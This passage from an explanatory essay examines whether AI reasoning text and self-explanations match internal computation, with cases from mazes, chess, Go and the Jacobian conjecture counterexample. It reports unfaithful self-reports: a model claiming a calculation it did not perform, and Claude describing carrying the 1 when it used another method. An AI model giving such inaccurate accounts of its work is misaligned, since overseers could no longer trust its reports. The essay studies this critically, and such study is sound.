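Written steps do sometimes match what researchers find inside the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an article about the same research, describes a problem that required the square root of 0.64. The model wrote out its reasoning, and its internal features represented the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64. But when a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had done a calculation, and the researchers found no sign of one.

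### Worked steps from the wrong maze

Claude's explanation came after its answer, so it could not have helped to produce that answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and models usually do better on hard problems when they write one. This improvement does not establish that they solve the problem by following the written steps. *Beyond Semantics*, mentioned earlier, tested whether they do, using mazes because a program can check every step.

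The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each 30 squares by 30. The worked steps came from A*, the search method that DeepCubeA uses in modified form. These steps listed the squares the search considered, with the distance already travelled and an estimate of the distance left. The researchers trained one model on solutions alone, another on solutions with the correct steps, and a third on correct solutions preceded by steps from a different maze.

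| Training text | Solved, same type of maze | Solved, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct steps, then solution | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Steps from another maze, then solution | 83.3% | 11.7% |

The model trained on steps from other mazes never wrote a valid set of steps for the maze it was given, yet it solved slightly more mazes than the model trained on correct steps. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions widened the gap. The first model then solved 99.5 per cent of mazes of the familiar type, compared with 89.6 per cent for the second.

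Reinforcement learning could also make valid steps less common. One model had been trained on valid steps for another type of maze. During reinforcement learning, its accuracy on that type rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, while the share of its correct solutions that had valid steps fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent.

Some text clearly helped, because the model that saw only solutions did badly. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens gives it more computation before it answers. Replacing a small share of the correct steps with unrelated ones reduced accuracy, but replacing nearly all of them raised it again. The researchers suggest that the text's consistency matters more than its correctness.

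However, the models may have reached equal accuracy by different methods. The model trained on correct steps may have relied on them while the other solved the mazes another way, just as clock and pizza networks reach the same totals differently. Researchers could test this by changing one of the first model's steps as it writes and checking whether its route changes.

### Dots, padding and the 2026 debate

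According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, researchers at New York University showed in 2024 that meaningless strings of dots could sometimes replace a readable chain of thought. In the Countdown experiments, however, training Llama on meaningless placeholder tokens brought little benefit. This may be because dots give a model more computation but, unlike written numbers, cannot record an intermediate result for later steps to use.

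By 2026, researchers disagreed about what a chain of thought is. Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group ran the maze experiments, told Quanta Magazine that it may work like mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter. In *Position* (2025), his group argues that researchers should stop calling such text reasoning or thinking. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, by contrast, says the company's model reasons "like a human would". He also dismissed earlier critical results from Apple as the product of a training quirk in now obsolete models.

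Bubeck pointed to the chain of thought that OpenAI published for its solution to the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry. But the published text was a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model, so outsiders cannot use it to test how the original text affected the answer. The solution itself does not settle the disagreement either, because Kambhampati accepts that reasoning models can solve hard problems and disputes only the explanation of how they do so.

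The text can also mix padding with essential steps. Quanta describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30 to 60 per cent of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions, and removing half of the steps barely reduced accuracy. The other 40 to 70 per cent had more than a minimal effect, so changing one of those could well change the answer.

Two papers from 2026 give more weight to the content of the reasoning text. One of them, *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, separates the meaning of the text from the extra computation that comes with its length. It argues that a fair test must change the length but keep the same facts, operations and intermediate values, and it concludes that content matters rather than length.

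*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) adapted the maze experiments to school-level mathematics problems and got a different result. On problems longer than those in training, models trained on correct steps did far better than models trained on steps from another problem or on heavily shuffled steps.

Although the model was trained on correct steps, it did not always write correct steps later. Only 0.5 per cent of its correct answers followed invalid steps on problems with 15 operations, but 31.6 per cent did on problems with 23. Half of the invalid solutions to the 23-operation problems passed every check on their format and arithmetic. Training on the steps had helped the model learn to solve longer problems, but the steps it wrote for those problems were less likely to show a valid solution.

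### Choosing between descriptions

In all these cases, more than one description fits the ordinary behaviour, so more correct answers do not help to choose between them. Unusual inputs can help if the descriptions predict different behaviour on them, as the clock and the pizza do for opposite numbers on a circle. Most of the puzzles that the chess network Leela solves fit the idea that it finds a good line and plays it, but the forgotten puzzles do not.

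The same approach works for written reasoning. In the cinema problem from earlier, the adults paid £15 extra in total, at £3 each, so there were five adults. Suppose a researcher changes the written £15 to £12 and lets the model continue. If the model uses that number, it should answer four. If the text only gives it more time to compute, it should still answer five. It might also answer five because it noticed the mistake and corrected it, so the researcher would need to check for an actual correction and not just the word "wait".

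Changing activations can also distinguish between descriptions, but only if the change affects one mechanism and leaves the rest of the network working normally. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) shows how a cruder change can mislead. He trained a language model to play chess with "silent thoughts", activations that the model feeds back into itself instead of writing words. After reinforcement learning, 61 per cent of its moves were legal.

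The content of the model's silent thoughts seems to have had little to do with whether its moves were legal. When Kshirsagar replaced the thoughts with random noise of the same size, or with one fixed set of numbers for every position, there was no detectable difference. Removing them completely caused only a small loss. Replacing them with zeros left only 9 per cent of moves legal, which on its own would suggest that the model depended on their content, but the zeros had probably disrupted the model more generally.

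## Teaching people strategies that have no human name

Researchers who use probes or lists of strategies mostly find what they already had in mind, but a system may use strategies that nobody has named. To look for these, researchers can show people examples of the system's play and test whether they choose the same moves as the system in new positions. If people do better after studying the examples, the examples probably share something that a person can learn, even if nobody can yet describe it. Failure is harder to interpret, because the strategy may be too difficult for people or the examples may have nothing in common.

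### Finding concepts in AlphaZero's choices

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach four chess grandmasters strategies from AlphaZero that have no human name, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, later published in *PNAS*). They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass to another to help with a task. Earlier work had mostly looked for known human concepts in single positions, whereas this study looked for concepts that motivate a plan lasting several moves.

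The researchers started with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. Such positions probably depend on something that AlphaZero learned late in training. For each position, they took the line of moves that AlphaZero's search preferred and several lines that it rated worse. They assumed that the preferred line contains more of some concept at every step, and looked for a direction v in the activations such that

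v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and of a worse one, respectively. Among the directions that satisfy the inequality, they chose the one with the smallest |v₁| + |v₂| + …, the same penalty as in the earlier chess probes. (A working version also has to exclude v = 0, which satisfies the inequality trivially.) For plans that work by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality.

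The researchers checked the method on themes that chess teachers already use. On a standard set of strategic puzzles, the inequalities also held for 92 per cent of the examples they had kept back. Steering AlphaZero's network with a theme's direction could help it solve more puzzles on that theme.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

The method produced many directions that were useless for teaching, such as ones that applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested each candidate on a "student", an earlier version of AlphaZero. They collected positions that showed the concept strongly and chose a student that agreed with the final AlphaZero on fewer than 20 per cent of them. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the others. When they instead trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, as a control, it improved much less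 on the concept. Testing the candidates this way removed 97.6 per cent of them.

A second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from top-level human games through the network. For each set, they found the main directions in which the activations varied, then tried to rebuild v from those directions. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games always gave the more accurate reconstruction. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates, so about 17 or 18 of every 1,000 passed both filters.

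The novelty filter is a weak test of whether people know a concept. It compares AlphaZero's activations on two sets of games, and players may know an idea that rarely appears in their games.

### A puzzle about a bishop and a pawn

In one puzzle, White's bishop would naturally go to the square e3, and the grandmaster put it there. AlphaZero moves it to g5 first. If Black attacks it by advancing a pawn to h6, the bishop retreats to e3. The position is then the same as if the bishop had gone straight to e3, except that Black's pawn is on h6, which leaves Black's king more exposed.

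This difference matters a few moves later. In one line, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, then continues developing the other pieces. White is better in that line if the pawn is on h6, but lost if it isn't.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that human players also use bishop moves to provoke pawn weaknesses, but suggest that the planned queen sacrifice may be new. They describe the overall concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's, and exploiting tactical weaknesses. Many good chess moves would fit that description, so the test of whether players could find AlphaZero's move in new puzzles is more informative.

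### How the four grandmasters did

The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. The results do not identify them individually. Each received puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept at each stage:

1. They solved a first set of puzzles without help.
2. They studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and some of its calculations.
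3. They solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper gives percentages, and readers can work out the counts from the number of puzzles each player saw.

| Grandmaster | Before study | After study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +41.7 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25.0 |
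| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +16.7 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) | +6.3 |

Together, the four players found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 52 afterwards. The gain is encouraging, but the sample is very small, and one player improved by only one puzzle. If each player's score were as likely to fall as to rise, all four would rise by chance about one time in 16.

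The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. A grandmaster who has just seen a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions may learn that the obvious move is usually wrong and start looking for quieter moves. That could raise their score without teaching them any particular concept. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. Researchers could test the first possibility by having some players study puzzles on unrelated concepts, as they did with the student network, and the second by swapping the two sets of puzzles for half the players.

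Scoring players by whether they chose AlphaZero's move also introduces errors. In the final stage, the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, so they may have understood more than their scores suggest. Some puzzles had several equally good answers, so a player could choose a different move from AlphaZero's without missing anything important.

Results varied between concepts. On the concept with the bishop puzzle, a grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying and two of four afterwards. On another, which involved valuing space over material, a grandmaster found a correct move before studying but missed one afterwards.

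AlphaZero's move is also not always the best one for a person to copy. In one drawn endgame, it chose a pawn move that forced the draw immediately. A grandmaster objected that almost any other move would have carried no risk and kept some chance that a human opponent would make a mistake. AlphaZero gives such moves no extra value because it calculates as if its opponent plays as well as it does.

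Even a large, well-controlled gain would not show that the players had learned what the direction v represents, because they saw only moves and calculations and could have picked up some other regularity in the puzzles. Such a gain also would not show that v caused AlphaZero to choose those moves.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Go provides evidence on a much larger scale, because professionals have studied strong programs since AlphaGo beat the leading player Lee Sedol in 2016. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. They used a strong program to estimate the player's chance of winning after each move, then rated the move by comparing that estimate with the one for the move the program would have chosen.

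Human players made significantly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also made more moves that had not occurred in earlier games, and these new moves became more closely associated with good play. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs led players to abandon traditional strategies and explore new ones.

Players may instead have memorised the programs' moves, especially in the opening, where they already learn joseki by heart. This could produce both results, because a copied move would score well when evaluated by a similar program and would count as new if no professional had played it before. Good moves would be better evidence of understanding if they came later in the game, in positions that players could not have prepared for, or if they differed from the program's first choice. Other changes in how professionals train could also have contributed, since the study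 compares periods rather than players with and without access to programs.

### Writing tactics as readable rules

A strategy would be easier to teach if researchers could write it as a short rule. Krishnan and Martens (2022) tested seven such rules in *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*. One is to move a piece to a square where it attacks both the king and another piece, a tactic players call a fork. The rules came from patterns that a program called PAL had learned from labelled examples in 1992. The test therefore shows how well short rules work as a format for chess tactics, but not whether they can capture something new from a neural network.

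Krishnan and Martens applied the rules to 325,830 positions from online games and measured how much worse the suggested moves were than an engine's best moves, so lower scores are better. When the engine was Stockfish 14, all seven rules did worse than random legal moves, scoring between 339 and 748 compared with 328 for random moves. When the engine was Maia, which imitates human players and was set to beginner level, five of the seven rules did better than random moves. They conclude that the rules resemble a beginner's play.

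The rules are clearly far from Stockfish's standard, but these figures do not establish that they are worse than random moves. A rule could suggest up to three moves, and its score adds up their errors with weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.5. If the random baseline suggested only one move, as the paper's description implies, three moves that were each as bad as the random one would score about 699, and only one rule did worse than that. Each rule's score also covers only the positions where the rule applies, and mistakes may be more serious in those positions. A fairer baseline would choose the same number of random moves in the same positions. The researchers proposed adding the rules to a weak engine to see whether it won more games, but they had not yet done so, so there is no measure of the rules' playing strength to compare with an engine's rating.

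Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, describe a way to learn rules directly from recorded moves. The work seems to date from about 2023, judging by its references. The researchers used 1,297 moves by beginners to learn the rules and tested them on 100 more. The rules imitated the beginners better than random moves did. The researchers left for future work the question of whether reading the rules improves anyone's play.

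The same method could in principle use AlphaZero's moves instead of beginners' moves. But such rules can combine only the terms researchers supply, such as which piece attacks which square, and a new strategy might need a term they have not supplied.

### Reconstructing a mathematical counterexample

In mathematics, people can confirm that an AI system's answer is correct without knowing the idea behind it. The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, concerns maps that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches volume near each point. If it is never zero, one can undo the map near any point. The conjecture is that another polynomial map then undoes the whole map.

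In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample with three variables, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map has no inverse because it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result with the proof checker Isabelle.

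It is hard to tell from the formula why it works. Akhil Mathew, the mathematician who had suggested the problem to Alpöge, said that one could check the result but "it would be nice to be able to tell a story" (Roytburg, 2026, *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*).

The mathematician Terence Tao worked out such a story within days. Tao (2026) writes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the formula at first looks like a miracle. For a typical map of this kind, about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant would all need to be zero, far more than the number of adjustable coefficients in the map.

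Tao's reconstruction starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. The same cubic can come from three such products:

s³ − 6s² + 11s − 6 = (s − 1)(s² − 5s + 6) = (s − 2)(s² − 4s + 3) = (s − 3)(s² − 3s + 2).

The product alone is therefore not enough to recover the factors. But a small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly. As long as the two factors have no root in common, someone who knows roughly where the linear factor's root was can still tell which of the new roots belongs to that factor. Multiplication is then reversible locally but not globally, as a counterexample requires.

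The linear polynomial as + bt and the quadratic cs² + dst + et² have five coefficients between them, but the counterexample has only three variables. Tao therefore imposes two conditions:

a²e − abd + b²c = 1 and ad + bc = 1.

The first condition ensures that the factors have no root in common and fixes their relative scale. The second sets one coefficient of the cubic to 1. The remaining step is to show that three free coordinates can describe all the solutions using only polynomials. If a is not zero, a, b and c determine d and e. If a is zero, the conditions become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, so b and c must equal 1, while d and e are free. Tao found coordinates that cover both cases. In these coordinates, the multiplication is Alpöge's map, apart from simple changes of variable.

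The three points that Alpöge's map sends to the same place now have a clear meaning. They correspond to the three ways of choosing a linear factor of

s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2).

Tao writes that he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why the second condition leaves a space that three coordinates can describe. Van Dobben de Bruyn later derived this step from a general geometric criterion (*Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line*, 2026).

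### Several routes to the same formula

Tao's reconstruction explains why the counterexample works, but not how Claude found it. Other mathematicians reached essentially the same map in different ways. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) describes an explanation by David Speyer based on the tangent lines of a curve.

In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026) used mostly school algebra and calculus. He started with x + x²y + x³z as the third part of the map because it has x as a factor, which is impossible for any part of a reversible polynomial map. He then assumed that the other two parts contained z only to the first power, and made the simplest choice at each later step. The result matches Alpöge's map after the variables are rescaled.

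These routes are all mathematically sound, but Claude may not have followed any of them. Van den Essen also already knew the answer, and he chose his starting point after a colleague pointed out that the third part of Alpöge's map has a factor of x. Van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985, writes that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the example, apart from the use of AI. Alpöge did not respond to Roytburg's request for comment.

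An explanation from an AI system would not answer the question either. Van Dobben de Bruyn notes that Andy Jiang used AI to find a geometric explanation a day after the announcement, but that explanation could be another reconstruction. When Claude explained how it had added 36 and 59, it similarly described carrying the 1, which was not the method it had used.

A record of the original attempts would be better evidence, because the routes would involve different intermediate steps. If Claude had followed something like Tao's route, early drafts might contain products of linear and quadratic polynomials. If it had followed something like van den Essen's, they might show it fixing the third part of the map first and then solving for the others. As with any written reasoning, researchers would also want to change an intermediate step and see whether the final formula changed.

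The reconstructions are much better evidence of what people learned. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Roytburg that understanding something means being able to regenerate it from the idea. Mathematicians can now do this, and Gao, with help from Claude Fable 5, used the geometric construction to produce counterexamples in every dimension above two, including a five-dimensional map that typically sends 12 points to the same place.

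People therefore have a general method for building counterexamples, whereas Alpöge's announcement gave only one counterexample. Researchers could test whether the model also had a general method by asking the original version of Claude Fable 5, without internet access, for a map that typically sends four points to the same place. Anthropic released that version in June, before any of these explanations existed, so it could not have learned the method from them.
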